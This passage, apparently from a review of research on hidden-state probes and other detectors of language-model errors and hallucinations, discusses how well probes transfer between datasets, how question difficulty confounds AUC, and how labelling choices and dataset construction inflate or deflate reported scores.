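With ordinary labels, flexible classifiers often transfer worse than simpler ones when the training data are narrow. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole model did worse than a probe after training on one kind of task, but much better after training on many. Among the linear probes, logistic regression beat the difference of means by seven percentage points when the training data included the test datasets, but was slightly behind on new kinds of task. A non-linear probe is a reasonable choice when the training data are varied, but better results on the kinds of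 question it was trained on don't imply better results on others.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* also reports that a probe can need more dimensions to work on other datasets than on the one it was trained on. When the network was retrained using only the 16 directions along which Gemma's hidden states vary most on TriviaQA, its training dataset, it kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and HaluEval but lost all of it on PopQA. With 256 directions, it did as well on PopQA as with the full hidden states.

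### Selecting features, or just using fewer?

Another approach is to keep only the parts of the hidden state that work across several datasets. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) tried this with in-advance probes on Gemma 3 4B. It used nine sets of medical questions, from exams to patient forums, and five sets of questions about a supplied passage.

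They ranked the 2,560 entries of the hidden state by how strongly each one differed between right and wrong answers in the training sets, and kept the top 250. As a control, they drew 250 entries at random, ten times. The average AUCs were:

| Training data and features | Medical questions | Passage questions |
|---|---|---|
| One other set, all entries | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| All other sets, all entries | 0.63 | 0.76 |
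| All other sets, 250 random entries | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| All other sets, best selection of 250 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| The test set's own training data, all entries | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Random entries account for about four fifths of the gain from selection on medical questions and three fifths on passage questions. The remaining gain is too small to distinguish from zero for either group. The best selection method differed between the two groups, and choosing it after seeing the results makes selection look slightly better than it is.

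Overfitting probably explains this, since the pooled training sets had only about 1,300 to 2,600 examples for 2,560 weights. Stronger regularisation might have helped as much as dropping entries, because the strongest penalty Jafar and colleagues tried was selected for every full-size probe. A paper that attributes better transfer to "stable" or "universal" features needs a comparison with random features to rule out the possibility that the gain comes from having fewer weights to fit.

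The selected medical entries were not very stable. Only 11% differed between right and wrong answers in the same direction in all eight training sets. Jafar and colleagues raised this share to 58% by selecting for a consistent direction, but the AUC was then 0.68, the same as with random entries.

Even without selection, probes trained on the pooled data did about as well as probes trained on the test set's own questions. This comparison somewhat favours pooling, because the test set's own training data had only about 420 examples, sometimes with very few errors. Adding labelled examples from the test set to the pooled training data helped little. On medical questions, adding ten or fewer slightly lowered the AUC, and adding 50 raised it from 0.62 to 0.64.

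Training probes on several datasets together did not help them work across tasks. Probes trained on all the medical sets had an average AUC of 0.50 on passage questions, and those trained on all the passage sets averaged 0.49 on medical questions. Individual results ranged from 0.36 to 0.74, though the highest came from a test set with only eight errors.

### Which training questions transfer best?

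Training on varied questions most consistently helps a probe work on new ones. It raised accuracy in the experiments of Liu and colleagues and AUC in those of Jafar and colleagues. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the best single training dataset was TriviaQA, which covers many topics. Probes trained on their narrower datasets transferred well to some question sets and poorly to others.

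The skill that the questions require also matters. Trivia-trained probes did well on questions about cities, birth years and medals, which all test factual recall, as do PopQA and HaluEval's questions without their passages. GSM8K requires several steps of calculation, and answering from a passage requires more reading than recall. Simple arithmetic fits this pattern less neatly, possibly because a model answers short sums partly from memory, so that a familiar sum resembles a familiar fact.

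A third influence is how error rates vary by topic within the training data. If a model is wrong more often on one topic, the average hidden state for wrong answers shifts towards that topic, and the probe partly becomes a topic detector. This helps on new data only if the same topics are hard there. On RAGTruth, it produced a high AUC that disappeared on other datasets. Training on a mixture of datasets does not automatically remove the problem, because topic still predicts errors when some datasets are harder than others. Balancing right and wrong answers within each dataset before pooling them would remove the problem.

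### Correctness or confidence?

The two sides' findings overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Orgad and colleagues reject a universal signal but find that probes transfer between tests of factual recall, where Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also find most of their transfer. Liu and colleagues argue for a universal signal, although their probes trained on a single dataset fail on others. A modest common signal, plus stronger signals specific to each skill or dataset, would explain most of these results.

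The common signal may not be about correctness. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had some of the lowest probe scores, lower than questions it tried to answer and got wrong. They suggest that the direction their probe uses can also be interpreted as confidence. They counted "I don't know" replies as errors, so some of the transfer may come from predicting when a model will decline to answer. Orgad and colleagues excluded refusals, which may be one reason their results look worse.

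In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its answers to TriviaQA questions and asked whether each was correct. Their main probe, which reads the line break after the answer, predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer was right. The two often differ, since the model called 68% of its wrong answers correct.

Kumaran and colleagues report that this error-detection signal carries over between TriviaQA and MNLI. They also trained probes to predict whether the model would correct a wrong answer on a second attempt, but the directions of these probes for the two tasks were almost at right angles. So a model's assessment of its answer may generalise better than information about whether it can produce the right one. This agrees with Lu's finding that probes trained on correctness in one subject tended to follow the model's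 own assessment in another.

A general confidence signal would still detect many errors, because models are usually less confident when they are wrong. It would do worst on confident mistakes, but it could detect some of them. For example, Tan and colleagues' trivia-trained probes performed well above chance on self-consistent errors in SciQ.

None of these studies trained probes on a wide range of tasks using the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues trained on many kinds of task but used supplied answers, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and Jafar and colleagues used the model's own answers but trained on one kind of task at a time. So it is unknown how far training on more varied tasks could close the gap on tasks such as GSM8K.

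## How much of the AUC comes from question difficulty?

On TriviaQA, a text embedding of the question predicted models' errors slightly better than probes on their hidden states did. So part of a probe's AUC may come from recognising hard questions. That part would reveal little about what the model knows and nothing about whether a particular answer is right.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

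Seo and colleagues propose a way to measure how much the question contributes to a probe's AUC. They ran each question through sBERT, a text encoder with only 23 million parameters, and trained a small neural network on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer correctly. The encoder receives nothing from Llama and is too small to contain many facts, so they treat the resulting AUC as the question's contribution.

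The AUC was 0.83 on ParaRel, 0.70 on HotpotQA, 0.69 on Explain and 0.67 on Mintaka. The probe on Llama's own hidden states scored only 0.06 higher on ParaRel.

Seo and colleagues identify three shortcuts that a text classifier can use. The first is incomplete answer lists. For a ParaRel question about which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, the only accepted answer is physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Many answers to questions about fields of work are therefore marked wrong, and a classifier can improve its predictions by recognising this kind of question. The second shortcut is topic, because Llama's accuracy on ParaRel is close to 0% for some kinds of fact and close to 100% for others. The third is the form of the question. On Mintaka, Llama got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with a numerical answer.

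They then removed some of these clues. For ParaRel, Mintaka and Explain, they tested on topics absent from the training data. They also dropped Mintaka's yes-or-no and numerical questions, and HotpotQA's comparison questions, which offer two options or ask for a yes or no.

| Dataset | Text classifier, before | Text classifier, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
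| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The text classifier loses most of its advantage over chance on ParaRel and HotpotQA, and the probe's AUC falls on all four datasets. This suggests the probe was using some of the same clues as the classifier. Where the topics changed, though, part of the fall may be the usual drop in AUC when a probe is applied to new topics.

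### Can the question's share be subtracted?

To estimate how much comes from the model itself, Seo and colleagues subtract the text classifier's AUC from the probe's. On ParaRel the difference grows from 0.06 to 0.13 when the topics are new, and on HotpotQA it also grows once the comparison questions are gone. They conclude that probes make more use of information about the model when the question gives less away. Explain goes the other way, with a difference that shrinks from 0.15 to 0.07. (For HotpotQA, the paper gives the text classifier's AUC as 0.70 in one place and 0.68 in another, and subtracts the lower figure.)

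The subtraction assumes that contributions to the AUC add up, which they don't. Take two independent signals that each have an AUC of 0.80. If their scores are normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, the best combination of them satisfies

$$\left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{both}})\right]^2 = \left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{1})\right]^2 + \left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{2})\right]^2,$$

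which gives 0.88. Subtracting one signal's AUC would credit the other with 0.08, although it is 0.30 above chance by itself.

The same formula gives the opposite result for ParaRel. The signal that the probe adds to the text would have an AUC of 0.78 in the original data and 0.69 on new topics, so it gets weaker. The formula is also doubtful because it assumes that information about the question and information about the model are independent, which is unlikely. But the reversal shows that the growing difference is poor evidence that probes switch to information about the model.

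The text classifier is also a debatable measure of question difficulty. It learns from Llama's right and wrong answers, so if Llama is unusually weak at history, the classifier learns that weakness and the method counts it as question difficulty. On the other hand, the encoder is too small to distinguish which of two names is more obscure. Obscurity makes a question harder for almost any model, but the method would count its effect as Llama's knowledge about itself.

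### Obscure facts and recent facts

A different approach is to choose questions so that an obvious clue, such as the date of the events they ask about, no longer helps the probe. A model's training data contains little or nothing about events after its training cutoff, the date at which that data ends. If a test set mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about recent ones, a probe can do well by telling the two apart.

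*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions built to break this link. Besides well-known older facts and facts from after the cutoff, it includes obscure older facts, which were probably in the training data but which small models often get wrong. A typical question is who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B, the study's main model, named a different actor.

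| Category | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 62% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 33% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 19% |

A question's date can strongly predict whether the model answers it correctly. Qwen answered 54 of the 70 older history questions correctly but only 13 of the 127 recent ones. A score based only on whether a history question falls before or after the cutoff would therefore have an AUC of 0.84. Nearly every recent question names a year, so a simple text classifier could identify the recent questions in the whole set with about 95% accuracy.

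Kazei compared a probe on the last token of the prompt with four classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject area and category. Over all 784 questions, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of the four. It was 3.0 points ahead on the older questions and 2.5 points behind on the obscure ones. Accuracy varied by three to six points between parts of the data, so none of these differences is clear. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because it used the best of 29 layers. For this model and these questions, the hidden state adds little or no detectable information beyond the question's text.

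The result does not hold for every model. Kazei repeated the comparison on PopQA and TriviaQA, using samples in which half the answers were correct. The probe's lead over the best text classifier was 4 points on PopQA and 10 on TriviaQA for Qwen3-1.7B, but 25 and 21 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama often refuses to answer, and refusals count as incorrect, but the probe still led by 21 and 18 points when they were excluded. Model size does not explain the difference, since the probe's lead on PopQA was only 6 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from Llama's later training, in which its developers taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer wrongly. No experiment has tested this by changing the training of a single model.

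ConfabQA has flaws, though they don't affect the findings on PopQA and TriviaQA. An automated check of 400 of the recent questions flagged 22 as having a wrong answer or false premise and 43 as ambiguous. According to the dataset's own dates, 107 of the supposedly recent facts were already true before its stated cutoff. The line between "obscure" and "well-known" is also a matter of judgement.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

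Text classifiers can only remove the difficulty that they detect. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes all of it.

Bulut first tested how high an AUC difficulty alone could produce, using 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. Bulut scored each solution by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, without looking at the solution or the problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt was right. The AUC was still 0.873. On a set of hard science questions with 256 attempts each, the same method reached 0.917. Published probes for reasoning models have AUCs between 0.79 and 0.95, so difficulty could in principle account for most of them.

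To test whether question difficulty accounts for a probe's AUC, Bulut rebuilt a probe that reads hidden states four tokens into a solution, for which Joey David had reported an AUC of 0.84. The test used 128 maths problems that a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model had attempted 256 times each. The rebuilt probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849. When Bulut compared only solutions to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions, the AUC was 0.496, with a confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.527.

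Reading the hidden states later in the response did not improve the within-question AUC, which stayed near 0.5 at all ten positions Bulut tried, up to 512 tokens. The pooled AUC fell to 0.68 after eight tokens, 0.59 after 16 and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Bulut attributes this drop to the fact that the first few hidden states still reflect the problem statement, and this information fades as the model writes.

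Difficulty is so useful for predicting correctness across problems that a probe may fail to learn a weaker signal that distinguishes solutions to the same problem. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, leaving only the differences between its solutions. The AUC was 0.49 after four tokens and peaked at 0.56 after 32.

Separate probes for each problem found a strong early signal in three of the 22 problems, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these, the wrong solutions were typically four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without much reasoning. The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong solutions, so errors this easy to detect are rare.

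### Token certainty and agent runs

The same contrast appears with signals from the model's output. Zhou and colleagues tested measures of how certain five reasoning models were about each next token, on competition maths and hard science questions. Their best measure, averaged over the whole response, ranked a correct response above a wrong one in 80% of pairs from different questions but only 58% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUC was 0.80 because 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

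Certainty measured at the start of a response already predicted well how often the model would get that question right, but it barely separated right from wrong responses to the same question. Certainty measured near the end separated them better. Using only the tokens of the final answer gave an average within-question AUC of 0.63.

Results are similar for agents, which use tools and work through a task over many turns. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analysed several collections in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In 80,036 runs by three coding agents, a score based only on how often the agent's other runs at the same task failed had a pooled AUC of 0.945. Predictors that used the agent's behaviour in its first five turns had a pooled AUC of 0.69 and a within-task AUC of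 0.54.

They also trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models, each of which attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. The probes read the last token the model had written after one, three, five or ten turns. Within tasks, the average AUCs were 0.513 and 0.509. The first model's sample was large enough that a within-task AUC of 0.55 or more would probably have been detected. A baseline using three measures of the run's length so far had a higher pooled AUC than this model's best probe at all four points, but it was also at chance within tasks.

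The signal gets stronger as a run goes on. For the three coding agents, the within-task AUC of the behavioural predictors rose to 0.65 after 20 turns. The signal also tends to be stronger for weaker agents. In a collection with 17 models, the AUC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This may be because weak agents fail in more obvious ways, but the models also differ in other respects.

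### Probes that do separate them

The best evidence that hidden states can separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question early in a response comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, an unusual 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times, and tested it on logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe read the hidden states up to the 48th token of the response, and Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then.

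Kirin's comparison across questions measures how much the hidden states improve a classifier that already has other information. On 1,164 puzzles, adding the hidden states to a classifier that used token probabilities raised its AUC by 0.153. When the classifier also used features of the puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, adding the hidden states raised the AUC by only 0.053, from 0.681 to 0.734. The confidence interval for this gain just includes zero.

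The probe scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one in 74% of 73 pairs from 43 puzzles (interval 63.6% to 83.1%). Both answers in a pair were to the same puzzle, so difficulty can't explain this result. A classifier given only the token probabilities and puzzle features scored 0.52.

The probe may be detecting rushed answers. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong response stated its answer sooner than the right one in 78% of pairs. The probe's AUC was 0.76 on those pairs and 0.52 on the rest. A simple classifier that used the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, so the signs of rushing are visible in the text. As in Bulut's two problems with very short wrong solutions, an early signal appears where the model goes wrong by cutting its reasoning short.

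Kirin could not establish the effect on GSM8K, where the within-question AUC was 0.53, or on a related version of the model, where it was 0.57. Both intervals include 0.5, the value expected by chance.

Probes that read later in the response may be better at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues used an answer probe to choose among 30 samples per question, and accuracy rose on some questions, which requires this ability. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) measures it directly in reasoning models, using ten samples per question. The probe's within-question AUC was well above chance, though lower than its pooled AUC on every dataset. Counting how many of the ten samples gave the same answer worked about as well.

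| Study | Signal | Pooled AUC | Within-question AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | Hidden states after 4 tokens, maths | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Behaviour in the first 5 turns, coding agents | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Token certainty over the whole response, maths and science | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Kirin | Hidden states up to token 48, logic | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Kirin | Hidden states up to token 96, GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.53 |
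| Kirin | Hidden states up to token 32, logic, related model | 0.65 | 0.57 |

### Confound or useful signal?

Whether question difficulty is a confound depends on the claim the AUC is used to support. It clearly is one if the claim is that a model can detect how its current attempt is going, and most of the early signals in the table give little support to that claim.

A within-question test can't settle the separate claim that a model knows which questions it can answer. Suppose one model has learned where a minor historian was born and always answers correctly, while another hasn't and never does. A probe that reflected what each model knows would score the first model higher, whereas a measure of general difficulty would score them equally. But neither model gives both right and wrong answers to this question, so a within-question test would leave it out. Even on the questions the test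 includes, a perfect in-advance probe would have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

Self-consistent errors are excluded for the same reason. Testing whether a probe detects them requires comparing answers across questions and controlling for difficulty in some other way.

One could instead train two probes to predict model A's errors, one on A's hidden states and one on model B's. If both worked equally well, the signal would be about the question rather than what A in particular knows. Tan and colleagues did something close to this with self-consistent errors on SciQ. The hidden states of two smaller models were almost as informative as those of the model that wrote the answers, which suggests that little of the signal was specific to that model. Different models also share much of the difficulty on coding tasks. The success rates of the two agents that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed correlated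 at 0.86 across the 500 tasks.

How much of the AUC comes from question difficulty doesn't matter much to someone who has one answer to each of a thousand questions and time to check a hundred. A good measure of difficulty can find the answers most likely to be wrong. Pooled AUC is the right measure for this use, provided that the questions resemble those in the test set. But if a text classifier ranks the questions equally well, the model's hidden states aren't needed.

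Difficulty can also guide how much computation to spend. Zhou and colleagues used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many responses to sample for each question. Compared with always sampling 256 responses and taking the most common answer, their method used 82% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy only from 78.7% to 78.4%. That comparison doesn't show how much of the saving depends on certainty, because drawing fewer samples for every question would also save tokens.

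Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses by replaying recorded agent runs under a fixed token budget. One agent solved 167 tasks when it started with those that another model had solved most often relative to their token cost, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. That ordering relied on each task's average token cost, which nobody would know in advance, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the whole gain. In a similar test with the other agent, a monitor that stopped runs it predicted would fail did not increase the number of tasks solved at any budget. They estimate that such a monitor would need a within-task AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to be worth using, while the early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

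## How do labels and dataset construction change the AUC?

To label the answers used to train and test a probe, researchers usually have a rule or another language model compare each answer with a reference. There are too many answers for people to read. If the comparison produces predictable labelling mistakes, a probe can achieve a higher AUC by predicting them.

### Labels from word overlap

ROUGE-L is a common labelling rule that measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. If the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts (gaps allowed) has $\ell$ words, the answer has $n$ words and the reference has $m$, then

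$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}$$

Researchers often count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference scores above 0.3. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. If the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813", the answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has twelve words and shares one with the reference, so it scores 2/13 = 0.15 and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, no answer of more than five words can pass. If the reference is "24 episodes", the answer "23 episodes" scores 2/4 = 0.5 and counts as correct.

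Both examples come from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), which tests six detectors that need no training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. The researchers labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with a judge, the language model GPT-4o mini, which read the question, the reference and the answer. These are some of the AUCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches:

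| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, a measure of token probability | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| EigenScore, the spread of hidden states across samples | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.93 | 0.63 |

ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of these Mistral answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0%. Mistral often wrote more than the bare answer despite an instruction to be brief, so the ROUGE-L labels mostly separated short answers from long ones. As a result, answer length alone predicted those labels better than any of the six detectors did.

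Using a judge's labels can raise the AUC as well as lower it. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUC of semantic entropy rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Across the detectors and datasets tested with Mistral, the AUCs under the two kinds of labels correlated at only 0.55, so the choice of labels can change which detector looks best. Giving the models five example answers to imitate narrowed the gap between the two sets of AUCs, but the AUC of perplexity for Mistral on NQ-Open still fell from 0.80 to 0.63 with the judge's labels.

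None of the six detectors is a trained probe, and probes may be more vulnerable to this problem. Perplexity is a fixed formula that happens to vary with length, but a probe is trained to predict the labels, so it can learn to recognise long answers if the labelling is biased against them.

Wrong answers still tended to be longer when the judge supplied the labels, so ROUGE-L does not fully explain the link between length and errors. On TriviaQA, with example answers in the prompt, the length of Mistral's answer had an AUC of 0.73, close to the 0.77 for semantic entropy. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A detector's AUC therefore suggests that it measures something more sophisticated than length only if it beats a simple length baseline.

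### What the judge counts as an error

Using a language model to label answers avoids the crudest mistakes of word overlap, but the labels depend heavily on the model's instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic labels with human ones. One annotator labelled 900 answers that three models gave to 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. The annotator marked an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim, but accepted true details that the reference did not mention.

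The researchers gave seven judges two main definitions of a hallucination. The strict definition covered any claim that the reference did not support. The factual definition, like the annotator's, covered only contradictions and false details. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two sets of labels agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A second annotator's labels for 300 of the answers had a kappa of 0.81 with the first's. Some of the judges did much worse:

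| Judge | Answers by | Strict definition | Factual definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Llama 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.22 |

GPT-5.4 applied the strict definition almost literally. Of the 147 Mistral answers (out of 300) that the annotator accepted, GPT-5.4 marked 144 as hallucinations. An AUC computed from GPT-5.4's labels would depend on only three correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was much more lenient under the same instruction, so using a capable judge does not guarantee the intended labels.

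Valjakka and colleagues also checked whether the factual prompt did better only because it was longer and more structured. Adding structure to the strict prompt brought no detectable improvement, and a short version of the factual prompt worked about as well as the long one. Removing the extra details from answers cut the strict prompt's false alarm rate from 53% to 23%. This is good evidence that the definition itself causes most of the disagreement.

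ROUGE-L mostly missed hallucinations in Valjakka and colleagues' results, whereas Janiak and colleagues found that it rejected correct answers. The thresholds explain the difference. Valjakka and colleagues chose the thresholds that agreed best with the human labels, which were between 0.03 and 0.10, far below the usual 0.3. At thresholds this low, a wrong answer can be marked correct if it shares a word or two with the reference. No threshold raised agreement with the human labels above a kappa of 0.49.

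Even a judge with good instructions inherits mistakes in the reference, such as incomplete answer lists, and marks lucky guesses as correct.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Labelling mistakes that have nothing to do with a detector's score pull the AUC towards 0.5. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled wrong are really correct. If the mistakes are random, then

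$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For example, if half the answers are correct and 15% of all labels are flipped at random, then about 15% of the answers labeled correct are actually wrong, and about 15% of those labeled wrong are actually correct. This lowers a true AUC of 0.90 to 0.78. Two equally good probes can therefore have different AUCs because one test set has noisier labels.

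Mistakes that the detector shares have the opposite effect. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured both effects on a benchmark called TRIVIA+. Three models answered questions from supplied passages, some of them very long, and up to six annotators checked whether the passage supported each answer. The researchers then scored the same detectors against worse labels. They report F1, which combines precision with the share of hallucinations caught:

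| Test labels | Judge with three examples | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Human labels with 15% flipped at random | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Labels from a language model | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Both detectors scored higher on the language model's labels than on the human labels, though the two sets agreed only 75% of the time. The judge's score rose much more because the judge was nearly the same system as the labeller, with three examples added to the prompt, whereas the fine-tuned detector had learned from human labels. The judge's AUC of 0.93 therefore mostly measures how consistently one model judges the same answers.

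Systematic labelling mistakes inflate a detector's score only when the detector makes similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues also built label sets from the votes of annotators who had disagreed with the final label. The judge scored 0.68 and 0.64 on these, no better than on the clean labels.

The experiments did not include hidden-state probes, but the same reasoning applies to them. A probe that tracks a model's assessment of its own answers would appear more accurate if that model, or a similar one, also supplied the labels. Mistakes in the training labels did less damage. Fine-tuning on any of the four noisy sets lowered the detector's F1 on clean test labels by only 0.02 to 0.03.

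### Refusals

A reply such as "I don't know" is neither correct nor false, and researchers treat it in different ways. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did much the same. Orgad and colleagues dropped them, and Valjakka and colleagues labelled them as not hallucinated because a refusal makes no false claim.

The choice matters when a model refuses often. With example answers in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, which was about 27% of everything Janiak and colleagues counted as an error. Suppose a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones in 75% of pairs and above refusals in 97%, and ranks wrong answers above refusals in 90%. With Llama's mix of replies, its AUC would be:

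| Treatment of refusals | AUC |
|---|---|
| Counted as errors | 0.81 |
| Dropped | 0.75 |
| Counted as not hallucinated | 0.49 |

The score is equally good at detecting false answers in all three rows. A probe trained on the third kind of label would avoid the collapse by learning to give refusals high scores. Since refusals are easy to recognise, its AUC might exceed 0.75 without the probe detecting false answers any better.

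### Statements that the model would not write

Many high AUCs come from text that was written for the dataset rather than generated by the model being probed. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. They first closely reproduced the original results, using true statements and false ones made by randomly substituting a detail.

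They then made the false statements more plausible. For each fact, they used the model under test to compute the probability of every possible substitution, then sampled a false one from among the most probable. For example, "Tantalum has the symbol Cs" became "Tantalum has the symbol Tm". They kept only facts where the true version was among the most probable tenth of the candidates, which they took as a sign that the model knew the fact.

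In the last step, the model wrote the statements itself, as one-sentence answers to TriviaQA questions. The researchers sampled ten answers per question, had GPT-4o mini label them, and kept the questions the model got right about half the time. The table gives the accuracy at the best of five layers, where guessing would score about 0.5. In each row, the classifier was trained on the same kind of statement from other topics or quiz websites.

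| Statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random substitutions | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Plausible substitutions | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| The model's own answers | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Most of Llama's decline comes in the last step, which changes two things at once. The model now writes the statements itself, and the questions are ones it answers correctly only about half the time, whereas the earlier steps used facts it seemed to know well. Selecting these questions also makes the AUCs for the model's own answers lower than a probe would usually achieve on TriviaQA, because it removes the differences in difficulty between questions that normally help the probe.

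### Near-perfect scores on HaluEval

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports some of the highest AUCs in the literature. On HaluEval's questions, linear probes scored 0.997 or 0.998 for all three models tested. Each model read a passage, a question and one of the dataset's two answers instead of writing its own, and the probes used the hidden state at the answer's last token.

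With this design, wording could still be the cause. ChatGPT wrote only the false answers, so a probe could learn to recognise its style. A probe could also use length, since Janiak and colleagues found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer. The study includes no classifier that uses only the text, which would have shown how well such clues separate right answers from wrong ones.

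Another of its results makes a shallow explanation more likely. The researcher measured how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention over the preceding text. In the model's first layer, this measure alone had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval. The researcher interprets this as attention concentrating on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. But attention also tends to spread more widely over longer text, and the first layer has done little processing that could establish whether an answer is true.

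Results from Chen and colleagues also suggest that HaluEval's false answers are unusually easy to recognise. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B to detect hallucinations gave an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, compared with 0.83 for a judge that had no training examples. On TRIVIA+, where the hallucinations occurred naturally, fine-tuning gave a slightly lower score than the judge (0.66 against 0.69). Training should have helped on both datasets if the detector were mainly learning to check answers against passages.

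The same study reports that the probes beat methods based on repeated sampling by at least 0.37, but it attributes this gap to its own design. The samples depend only on the question, so these methods cannot distinguish the question's right answer from its wrong one. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how the methods compare.

### A control for wording

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B to measure how much of the reported progress comes from such clues. It adds a control that uses only the similarity in wording between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. Two of the detectors are logistic regressions on hidden states. One uses the last token at a single layer, and the other, called DRIFT, uses differences between layers.

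| Dataset | Wording control | Single-layer probe | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu (medical) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the text in the first four datasets reveals the label. When they repeated the HaluEval test with answers the model generated freely, DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is evidence against taking HaluEval scores at face value, although the new errors may also have been harder to detect for reasons other than wording.

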